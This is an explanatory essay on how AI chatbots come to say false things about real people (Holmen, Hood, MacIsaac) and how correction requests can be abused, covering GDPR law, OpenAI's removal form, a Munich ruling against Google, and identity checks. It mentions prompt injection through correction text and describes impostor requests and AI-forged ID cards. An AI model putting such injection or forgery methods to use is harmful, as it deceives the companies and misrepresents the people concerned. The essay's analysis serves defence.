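# Correcting what AI models say about individual people without letting requesters manipulate the model

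## How a model comes to say false things about a person, and where the error can be corrected

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use language models, as do the AI Overviews above Google's search results. Many people now use these products to look up other people, and some of the answers are false, including some that accuse innocent people of serious crimes. The errors have continued since the early chatbots. In July 2026, Google lost a bid to escape a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

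Someone who finds such an answer can ask the company to change it. A *correction request* is a demand, by or for a person, that a model stop making a claim about that person or make a different one. The *requester* is whoever submits the request, whether or not they are the person concerned. The company's options depend on what caused the false statement.

### Weights, training, prompts and retrieval

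A model's *weights* are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what text the model produces from a given input. Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first and longer stage, pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model predicts the next word better. The second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

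A trained model contains no entry under a person's name that someone could find and delete. OpenAI explains training by saying that "the numbers changed slightly" and that the model copied no sentences. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, quote this explanation but dispute the conclusion that the model therefore holds nothing about individuals. The name Obama often follows the phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner", and a model that has learned this pattern has learned something about him. A model also represents the surname Müller with different numbers depending on whether "Thomas" or "Gerd" (both German footballers) appears nearby. When there is little context, the numbers for different Müllers are more alike.

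A model produces an answer one word at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two users who ask the same question may therefore get different answers. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT identical questions about a dead chemistry professor in two conversations and got two different accounts, both wrong.

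Besides the user's question, the model usually receives a *system prompt*, instructions that the company writes and the software attaches to every conversation. Many products also use *web retrieval*, in which the software turns the question into a search, fetches some pages and gives them to the model to summarise. Neither changes the model's weights, which stay the same until somebody trains the model further. Training a large model from scratch can take months.

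Search engines are much easier to correct than AI models. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a search company can delist a single link, or wait for the publisher to take down the page, and the entry then disappears from the results. But deleting a page from the training text does not change a model already trained on it.

### Four sources of a false statement

**A falsehood repeated from training text.** Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models can replicate. Post-training removes some of these errors, mostly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A false claim about a private person is not a common misconception, so there is less reason to expect post-training to remove it. Binns found a clickbait website that quoted him, as a Cambridge professor, on whether an AI could replace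 an actor in the Harry Potter films. He teaches at Oxford and had never heard of the site. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. It is now on the web and may end up in the training data of future models.

A model can invent a story about a real person. In August 2024 a Norwegian father, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" The answer, which BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reproduces, described two boys, aged 7 and 10, dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It said Holmen had murdered them, tried to murder a third son, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. No one had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the digital rights group that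 took his complaint to the Norwegian regulator.

Nobody has found where the story came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with the name, and that journalists could not reproduce the answer in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Holmen had made other searches that day, including one for his brother, and noyb conceded to the BBC that these could have influenced the answer. ChatGPT most likely made the story up, though that does not explain why the family details were accurate.

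Why would a model invent facts about a person at all? Kalai and colleagues give a statistical answer. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. It has either met the date often enough to fix it or it has not. The authors prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from errors: the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of mistakes in sorting. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a lower bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

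error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. With a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text was true. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing from the training text.

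The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, and a model could avoid it by answering "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the guessing that persists after post-training to the usual tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for admitting ignorance. Under such scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match, so that at a threshold of 90% a wrong answer loses nine points.

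Models are more likely to say false things about ordinary people than about famous ones. They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are much more likely to make mistakes about someone whose name appears once in the training data, in an obituary or a local sports report.

A model can say false things about a person by mixing in facts about a *namesake*, another person with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave five models retrieved passages about each name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football coach's year of death. Each fact is true of somebody, so a checker who takes the facts one at a time would rate the biography fully accurate. When human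 annotators required all the facts about one apparent individual to fit one real individual, scores fell by 8% to 16%. The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information they needed to tell the men apart.

Those models are old now, but a name alone is still not enough to identify someone. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of people from the history of the Mongol world, includes five items that pair different people with identical names. Given only the names, all five models tested scored 0 out of 5. Five items make a tiny test, but the problem is general, because comparing spellings cannot distinguish two people whose names are spelled the same.

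A model can confuse two people even when their names don't match exactly. In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after Google's AI summary described him as a sex offender. The summary had blended his biography with that of a man who shared only his surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). Microsoft's Bing similarly merged Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran, with Jeffrey Battle, one of a group who had tried to join the Taliban, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*.

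A model can draw a wrong conclusion from retrieved pages even when they are accurate and about the right person. Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on. The Decoder attributes the error to misread sources. James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI Overview stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He also alleges that a false claim of a life sentence appeared again in June 2026, long after he had told Google of the errors. Google had not yet answered the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) came out.

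Real cases do not always fit under just one of these headings. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, is an example. In 2005 he was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. In 2023, members of the public alerted him that ChatGPT's answers described him as having been convicted of the bribery. Hood told The Courier that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some with entirely correct names, dates and places, and then claimed he had been jailed for 30 months. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that Hood had in fact been praised for "showing tremendous courage".

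Hood's name presumably appeared near words like "bribery", "charges" and "guilty" in many accurate articles. A model could learn from them that these words belong together without learning who did what, and then assign the roles wrongly. This explanation is a guess, and outsiders have no way to test it.

How an error can be corrected depends on its cause. If the model is repeating a falsehood from a web page, somebody can correct the page, though the model may not improve until its next round of training. If the model made the claim up, there is no page to correct. If it confused two people, the statements it drew on are true of the other person, so deleting them does new damage. If it summarized search results badly, the error can disappear or come back whenever the search returns different pages.

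### Four places to change the answer

A company can aim for *suppression*, where the model no longer states a claim, or *replacement*, where it states a different one instead. The company can intervene at four places.

| Place | What it alters | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A rule outside the model that stops certain text, for instance any output containing a given name (a *name filter*) | Suppression |
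| Stored correction | The text the model receives: software puts an approved record before it when a relevant question comes in | Suppression or replacement |
| Weight edit (*knowledge editing*) | Weights, so that the model asserts a chosen fact, without full retraining | Replacement |
| *Unlearning* | Weights, so that the model no longer produces certain information | Suppression |

Binns and Edwards call filters and added text surface-level measures because they leave the information in the weights unchanged, and they expect such measures to be brittle. In Holmen's case, the murder story stopped appearing once ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people, but noyb points out that the false material may still be inside the model. In Hood's case, OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message. Changing the weights acts on the stored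 information itself, but it risks a *side effect*, meaning any change in the model's behaviour beyond the requested one.

The effects of a correction depend on the method, as an invented example shows. A chatbot says that Jane Roe, an accountant, was convicted of embezzlement in 2019, but the人 convicted was another woman with the same name. A name filter would stop the chatbot from discussing anyone named Jane Roe. A stored correction could explain that the accountant and the convicted woman are two people, provided the software can tell which one a user means. Editing the model to say "Jane Roe has no conviction" would correct the error about the accountant but introduce one about the convicted woman. Making the model unlearn news reports of the trial would clear the accountant by removing a true public record.

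### A channel through which outsiders write to the model

Now suppose the other Jane Roe, who was convicted of embezzlement, sends the same request word for word, saying that the model is wrong about the conviction and asking the company to correct it. If the company believes her, it helps her hide her record from her next employer. If it becomes suspicious and refuses both requests, the accountant keeps losing clients over a crime she did not commit.

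A correction channel can fail by rejecting requests from people who have been wronged or by granting dishonest ones. A company that simply demands more proof will grant fewer dishonest requests but reject more legitimate ones. The stakes are higher than with an ordinary prompt because a granted correction changes the answer for everyone who asks, while a prompt normally affects only the user's own conversation.

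Dishonest requesters can abuse the correction process in several ways. An impostor can pose as the accountant and have the model assert things about her that she never asked for. The convict can prove her identity honestly and then lie about the facts, so that the company erases something true. An attacker can word a request so that a model that later reads it treats the text as instructions. This is called prompt injection, and Zhang and colleagues think corrections placed in the prompt may be vulnerable to it. A group can also submit so many requests that reviewers approve them without checking them properly, or that genuine requests wait for months. The number of requests can be large even without an attack. Google processed 3,231,694 requests to delist search results in the five years to May 2019, about 1,770 a day.

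## What the law requires and what companies do with a request today

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have false information about themselves corrected, so a company that operates in Europe cannot refuse every correction request just to keep out dishonest ones. The law's drafters were thinking of databases, where a clerk can find a record and change it, and regulators still disagree about how the law applies to a language model. Companies handle requests in their own ways, and German courts have begun to rule on the results.

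### Duties under the GDPR

The GDPR covers *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company must keep such data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if no one has complained.

Article 16 lets individuals demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them or fill in incomplete data. Article 17, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", lets them demand that a company delete their data, but only on certain grounds, such as when the company had no lawful basis for using it. The company can refuse if keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information.

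Under Article 12, a company must tell the requester within one month what it has done, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it may ask for more proof of identity. It may also refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request or charge a fee for it, but it then has to prove that the request fits that description. The power to refuse is not much use against a careful liar. If the convicted Jane Roe sends one polite letter with a plausible explanation, her request won't look manifestly unfounded until somebody checks the court records.

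In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Companies could then also refuse requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. But the Commission's draft applies this only to requests for access to one's data, so it would not address false correction requests. In September 2026 the package was still before the Council, where national governments negotiate, according to noyb's *EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans* (2026). noyb opposes the package, mainly because another clause would make most uses of personal data for AI automatically lawful.

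### Whether the law reaches inside the model

A false statement can still be personal data, since a right to correct inaccurate data would otherwise be pointless. It is harder to decide whether a statement the model invented is about anybody. Binns and Edwards consider the output "Mia Müller has lied". If the training text mentioned no Mia Müller, and the model only combined what it had learned about various Mias and various Müllers, they would accept that the sentence refers to no one, even if real Mia Müllers exist.

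Holmen's case is easier, because the murder story contained true details of his life. But on this reasoning, private people with common names and no online presence have the weakest claim. That seems like a bad result, because an employer who types in a job applicant's name will assume the answer is about the applicant.

A bigger dispute is whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores none. Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are usually smaller than a word, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In the authority's view, no fragment carries information about a person. Training stores only how the fragments relate to one another across all the text, and the model generates any sentence about Mia Müller anew.

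The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those codes, unlike tokens, serve to identify a particular device or car, and through it a person. Researchers have extracted training text from models, including information about people. The Hamburg authority argues that these attacks take so much expertise and money, and may be so legally doubtful, that they do not count as a reasonable means of identifying anyone.

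Binns and Edwards disagree, partly on factual grounds. GPT-4 handles "Müller", "Obama" and "Trump" as one token each, and the words around a name, such as "Thomas" before "Müller", are often enough to single out one person. Training turns text into abstract numbers, but so does compressing or encrypting a file, and encrypted text is still personal data for a company that holds the key.

The Hamburg authority had anticipated the comparison with encryption and pointed out that decryption restores the original exactly, whereas no key restores a model's training text. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, has a good answer, which is that the prompt is the key. Nobody needs an elaborate attack to make a chatbot give Donald Trump's date of birth. When it opened a public consultation, Germany's federal regulator also took the view that models can reproduce personal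 information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

The critics seem to be right about the technology, at least for people whom the training text describes at length. Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, calls the question unresolved but defends the Hamburg paper for shifting attention to outputs, where the GDPR plainly applies. He worries that treating the model itself as a database would force companies to retrain constantly. The Hamburg authority accepts that someone whom a chatbot misdescribes can demand rectification and, where applicable, erasure from whoever runs the chatbot. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a middle position in December 2024, saying that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model and that regulators must examine each case.

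How thorough a correction has to be depends on whether the law covers only a model's outputs or also its weights. If it covers only outputs, a company can leave the weights unchanged as long as a filter or stored correction reliably fixes the answer. If it also covers weights, a false association in them may break the law even if no user ever sees it.

The privacy advocate Alexander Hanff took the stricter view in 2023, after ChatGPT told people he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, and by his account the company put a filter on his name. He then demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with all training data containing his personal data. As far as Binns and Edwards could tell, OpenAI did not comply.

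### Complaints that wait for years

noyb has brought two complaints that could settle some of this. It filed the first with the Austrian regulator in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Christakis presumes that this was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI answered that it could keep the wrong date out of ChatGPT's responses only by blocking all information about the man. That, it argued, would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed about a public figure. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told him what data about him it processed.

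OpenAI replied, in effect, that it could not do what Article 16 requires. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, the European Data Protection Board's position was that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law, and that OpenAI should make it easier for people to have data corrected or erased.

The complaint has moved slowly. The Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement in May 2024, then decided in September that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises OpenAI because the company's European base is in Dublin, passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case-tracking page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in December 2025.

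The second complaint is Holmen's, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway on 20 March. noyb argued that the murder story violated the accuracy principle and that OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template response. It asked the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine.

noyb tried to keep this case away from Ireland. OpenAI's Dublin office, it argued, mostly employed salespeople and had no real say over the model. It found only 22 employees there on LinkedIn. The argument failed, or at least did not prevent the transfer: by June 2025 Ireland's regulator was in charge. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with no new entry since that June.

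Another complaint was resolved, and it shows how little OpenAI can find out about what its training data contains on a particular person. A Dutch requester asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all personal data it had used to train any model, and complained to the Dutch regulator that October. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that it has no index of people in the training data. OpenAI said it can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It had searched for the requester's verified email address and found nothing.

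OpenAI then promised to filter the requester's "verified personal data" out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The requester did not respond to the regulator's last letter, so the regulator treated the complaint as resolved, almost 23 months after the original request. The promise is limited, because an email address identifies one person but rarely appears in a news story. If a false story gives only the requester's name, OpenAI's search would presumably miss it, and the next model could learn the false claim again.

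### What OpenAI's form demands and offers

OpenAI now has a procedure for these requests, which it describes in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page it updated around May 2026. Anyone can apply, with or without a ChatGPT account. The form asks for:

- the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses
- links to specific chats that contain them
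- detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- a contact email address

A representative can apply on someone else's behalf, and OpenAI may ask for evidence of authority. The demand for links could be an obstacle, since a person who is told about a false answer by a client may be unable to reproduce it. Journalists who tried to reproduce the Holmen story could not.

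OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers the harm to the person, whether they have a public role, and whether the information is accurate, old, sensitive or from an official source. For criminal convictions, it also considers how much time has passed and whether the public still has an interest in knowing. It gives more weight to removal if the person was a child at the time. No single factor decides every case, but one strong factor can outweigh several others.

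Suppose both Jane Roes ask OpenAI to remove the statement that Jane Roe was convicted of embezzlement. The accountant's request should succeed if she can show that the convicted woman is someone else. The convicted woman's request should probably fail for now, because a court convicted her and the conviction matters to anyone about to hire her. But in ten or fifteen years an honest request from her may succeed, because OpenAI also removes true information that is no longer relevant. So a successful request is not evidence that the statement was false.

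A requester might get a response changed sooner by lying. OpenAI judges accuracy from the material that comes with the request and writes that it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". It asks for reliable supporting evidence and may ask questions, but the requester still chooses what OpenAI sees.

The procedure can suppress information but not correct it. If OpenAI grants a request, the information should stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses, though it stays on websites and in search engines. This is more precise than the all-or-nothing block that OpenAI described in 2024. Suppression would suit Holmen, who mainly needs ChatGPT to stop repeating the murder story. It is less useful to a man who wants ChatGPT to give his correct birthday, or to the accountant, who would be better off if ChatGPT explained that there are two Jane Roes.

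### Google's three weeks in Munich

Court papers show in detail how Google handled one complaint. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled in case 26 O 869/26 on false statements in Google's AI Overviews. The GDPR did not apply because the claimants, a publishing house and its subsidiary, were companies. They relied instead on the German right of personality, which protects the reputation of companies as well as people. Most of the court's reasoning about Google's responsibility does not depend on the claimants being companies, so individuals could probably use it too.

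On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected it with companies accused of luring customers into subscriptions. A search on 26 January gave a similar result. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

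The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand on 2 February, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still brought up an overview with similar main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the first notice, Google asked for more information.

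Newer versions of the overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Replacing the error with this warning is better than just deleting it, because the warning clears up the confusion that caused the error.

Google argued that it only runs a search engine. Under earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court, a search engine is liable for other people's pages only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this rule. The judges reasoned that an AI Overview gives its own answer in its own structure, and that this one made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, they considered the claims Google's own. The publishers also could not have sued the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claims.

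The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. But it held that after a complaint, the duty to check is not limited to obvious violations. Google can compare an overview with the pages it summarises without contacting their authors, but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

Under German law, whoever makes a factual claim that seriously damages a reputation must prove it. Google therefore had to show that the publisher demanded payment from customers who had already paid, or kept changing its name to avoid recognition. Google submitted critical customer reviews, but the judges found that reviews by unknown users on sites that do not check them prove very little.

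The publishers had the burden of proof on a less damaging claim, that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. Their sworn statement did not cover this point, so they lost on it without the court determining whether the claim was true.

This rule protects people against invented accusations, but it could also help people hide real misconduct. If a model repeats a true accusation that the company cannot prove, the company has to stop the model from repeating it. A convict would have trouble exploiting this, because a court record is good proof. Someone whose misconduct appears only in press reports or customer complaints would find it easier.

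Google also argued that the case was over because a machine-learning update had stopped the original text from appearing. The judges accepted that the text no longer appeared. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it came back, and even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce it again. The judges issued an injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This is a demanding standard for anyone who corrects a model, because it is not enough that the false answer has stopped appearing for now.

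The decision is preliminary, and Google announced an appeal in June (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026; Nieuws.nl, *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid*, 2026). Other German courts have been moving in the same direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a September 2025 ruling in Hamburg that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and a May 2026 decision in Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A Frankfurt court also accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false (PPC Land).

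Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The threshold for this designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra obligations, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

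These obligations concern risks to society at large, so they give Holmen no new way to correct what the model says about him. The designation probably does not protect OpenAI from liability either. Google Search has had the same designation since 2023, and the Munich court still held Google responsible for the claims in its AI Overview.

### Why notice matters in American law

Winning a defamation case is much harder in the United States. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. When a chatbot makes up an accusation during a conversation, nobody at the company knows about it, so fault is difficult to prove.

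Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Walters could not show that the company was at fault. Because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing, Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages.

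Robby Starbuck's case against Google differs on this point. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about false statements as early as 2023, and that its models kept making false claims about him. Google failed to get the suit dismissed, but that did not establish that his allegations are true. If he can prove them, Google will find it harder than OpenAI did to argue that it didn't know about the false statements.

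A correction request therefore changes a company's legal position before anyone has judged whether the request is honest. If the company ignores a request that turns out to be justified, that request becomes evidence against the company. But if the company deletes a true statement about an embezzler, the people who needed the warning will probably never find out, and would struggle to sue if they did. So a company that only wants to limit its legal risk has good reason to grant doubtful requests.

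## Checking who is asking and which person is meant

Before a company considers whether a claim is true, it has to check that the requester is who they claim to be and that the model's statement is about that person. The European Data Protection Board separates these checks in its guidance on access requests, in which people ask for a copy of their data. It calls confirming who somebody is *authentication*, and working out which data refer to them *identification*.

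A company needs to check both who is asking and which person is meant. The accountant and the convicted woman can each send a valid passport in the name of Jane Roe, but an employee cannot tell from the passports which of them stole the money.

### Matching a verified person to a statement

Suppose the chatbot's full answer is that Jane Roe, an accountant at a firm in Leeds, has a 2019 conviction for embezzlement. A reviewer can compare these details with what the requester can show.

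An email from the firm's own address or an entry in a professional register would connect the requester with the employer, and proof of address would connect her with Leeds. Both are useful, but they go out of date when people move or change jobs, and the chatbot may name a job she left years ago.

A birth year is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 100 women share the name and their births fall evenly across 60 years. The chance that at least one of the other 99 shares the accountant's birth year is 1 − (59/60)⁹⁹, or about 81%. The chance that at least one shares her full date of birth is about 0.5%. A news report of a trial is more likely to give the defendant's age than her date of birth, so a reviewer often won't have the full date to compare.

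The best evidence of who an answer is about is usually the page the answer came from, if there is one. That page may include a photograph, an age or the name of the court. OpenAI advises requesters to send the web addresses that appear in the chats they complain about, which should help. If the model invented the story, the reviewer has only the details in the answer.

Those details may belong to different people. In this example, the job and city fit the accountant, but the conviction fits her namesake. A reviewer who asks only whether the statement is about the requester could reasonably answer yes or no. It is better to check separately whom a reader would think the answer describes and whom the accusation is true of. If these are different people, the reviewer has found the error.

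If two women share a name and the answer gives only that name, the answer is true of one and false of the other. The company should then distinguish the two women rather than delete anything.

Organisations have made matching mistakes even with ordinary customer databases. Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues (2019), in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*, found that some replies to access requests included data about other people with the same or a similar name. They also describe how a stranger could obtain another person's data. If an old account had no email address on file, an organisation could link it to the first new account with the same name and date of birth. A stranger could open an account with those details and then request the other person's data.

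### How much proof a company may demand

Article 12(6) of the GDPR, which allows organisations to ask for more proof of identity when they have reasonable doubts, covers requests for correction and erasure as well as access. The European Data Protection Board says the check must be proportionate to the kind of data, the nature and context of the request, and the damage a mistake could do.

In one of the Board's examples, a customer with a password-protected account asks an online shop for her data, and the shop demands her identity card. The Board considers this disproportionate because the shop could instead ask her to log in, or send her a code by phone. It generally regards copies of identity documents as inappropriate, but accepts them in some cases, such as for health data. The company should then let people black out details it does not need, delete the copy after checking it, and keep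 only a note that the check was done.

In February 2022 the Dutch and Spanish authorities each fined an organisation for demanding a copy of an identity document from people who asked for their data, according to a commentary by the law firm AKD, *The explicit role of the principles of data minimisation and necessity* (2022). But *Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (Lauradoux and Santos, 2022) cites research in which data protection authorities themselves asked requesters for unnecessary documents.

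An AI company would find it harder than the shop to check the accountant's identity. She may never have used ChatGPT, and if she has, logging in proves only that she controls an account. The company has no phone number or purchase history to compare with her answers. OpenAI's demand for a government ID or "alternative proof" is therefore easier to defend than the shop's, although it applies to every requester, not just those whose identity is in doubt.

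### Impostors in the GDPR's first year

Two experiments tested these checks soon after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Both used access requests to obtain somebody else's data, with that person's consent. The organisations may well have improved since, but how they failed is still instructive.

Pavur and Knerr (2019), in *GDPArrrrr*, targeted Knerr herself. Pavur created a Gmail address in her name and sent a deliberately vague letter to about 150 organisations, using only information that a stranger could find or guess. He sent it in two waves of 75, and the second included details that the first had turned up. Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about her. Of these:

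- about a quarter released sensitive data without checking who was asking
- another 15% asked for proof that would be easy to steal or forge, which the researchers did not try to do
- about 40% asked for something beyond the attacker's reach, most often a login or an email from the registered address
- 5% wrongly replied that they had no data
- 3% misread the letter as a deletion request and deleted her account

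The released data included Knerr's US Social Security number, and a security firm sent old passwords that still worked on at least ten accounts. But the account deletions are the closest parallel to a correction request. Knerr could at least discover that an account had disappeared, while a surgeon would have no easy way of knowing that a chatbot had stopped mentioning her because a rival had sent a request in her name.

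Di Martino and colleagues also used forged evidence, impersonating two of their own co-authors in requests to 55 organisations. Fourteen organisations accepted requests only through a logged-in account, and none of those leaked anything. At the other 41, employees handled the requests by hand, and 15 of these organisations (37%) handed over full personal data.

Thirteen organisations asked for a scan of an identity card. The researchers took an image of a real card and replaced the name, birth date and photograph, using details from social media. Seven organisations accepted the altered image. The other six asked for further proof, which the researchers could not forge.

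The impostor also persuaded eight of the 41 to depart from their normal procedure, for instance by claiming to have lost access to an old email address. In Pavur and Knerr's experiment, a British rail operator first asked for a copy of a passport but then accepted a postmarked envelope instead.

### AI-forged documents and faces

Forging an image of an ID card took some effort in 2019. An underground service called OnlyFake later sold images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reports that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

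Das and colleagues also tested whether software could spot such forgeries. They used AI tools to put new text and faces into the layouts of real identity cards, printed 140 fakes on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They ran nine publicly available detectors on these pictures and on 136 images of genuine cards. At their default settings, the detectors accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. When the researchers tightened each detector until it accepted only 1% of the fakes, all nine rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards.

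The test was small, and its general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, are now old. Commercial systems trained on real documents may do better, but a US government test suggests that many are still poor. The Department of Homeland Security ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally between July 2025 and January 2026, with more than 2,000 identity documents from 24 states. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that of seven document-checking systems, one met the target for rejecting fakes and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents. Nearly half did no better than chance, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). Microblink sells such a system and did well in the test, so it has an interest in publicizing its competitors' failures.

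Face checks did better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that one part of the programme used 1,632 volunteers to test how well 16 companies' systems matched a selfie to the photograph on an ID, and that five met every goal. Another part tested *liveness detection*, which tries to tell a live face from a mask, photograph or screen. The best system let through none of the fakes (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*), but results varied widely between products.

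We can learn little about deepfakes from these results. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department did not announce an extension of the programme to AI-generated documents and faces until September 2026. An attacker may also be able to bypass the phone's camera with a *virtual camera*, which is software that feeds a prepared video into the identity check as if it came from the phone. *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (CyberSec24, 2026) cites a figure from Entrust, which sells identity checks, that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, though better detection could account for part of that rise.

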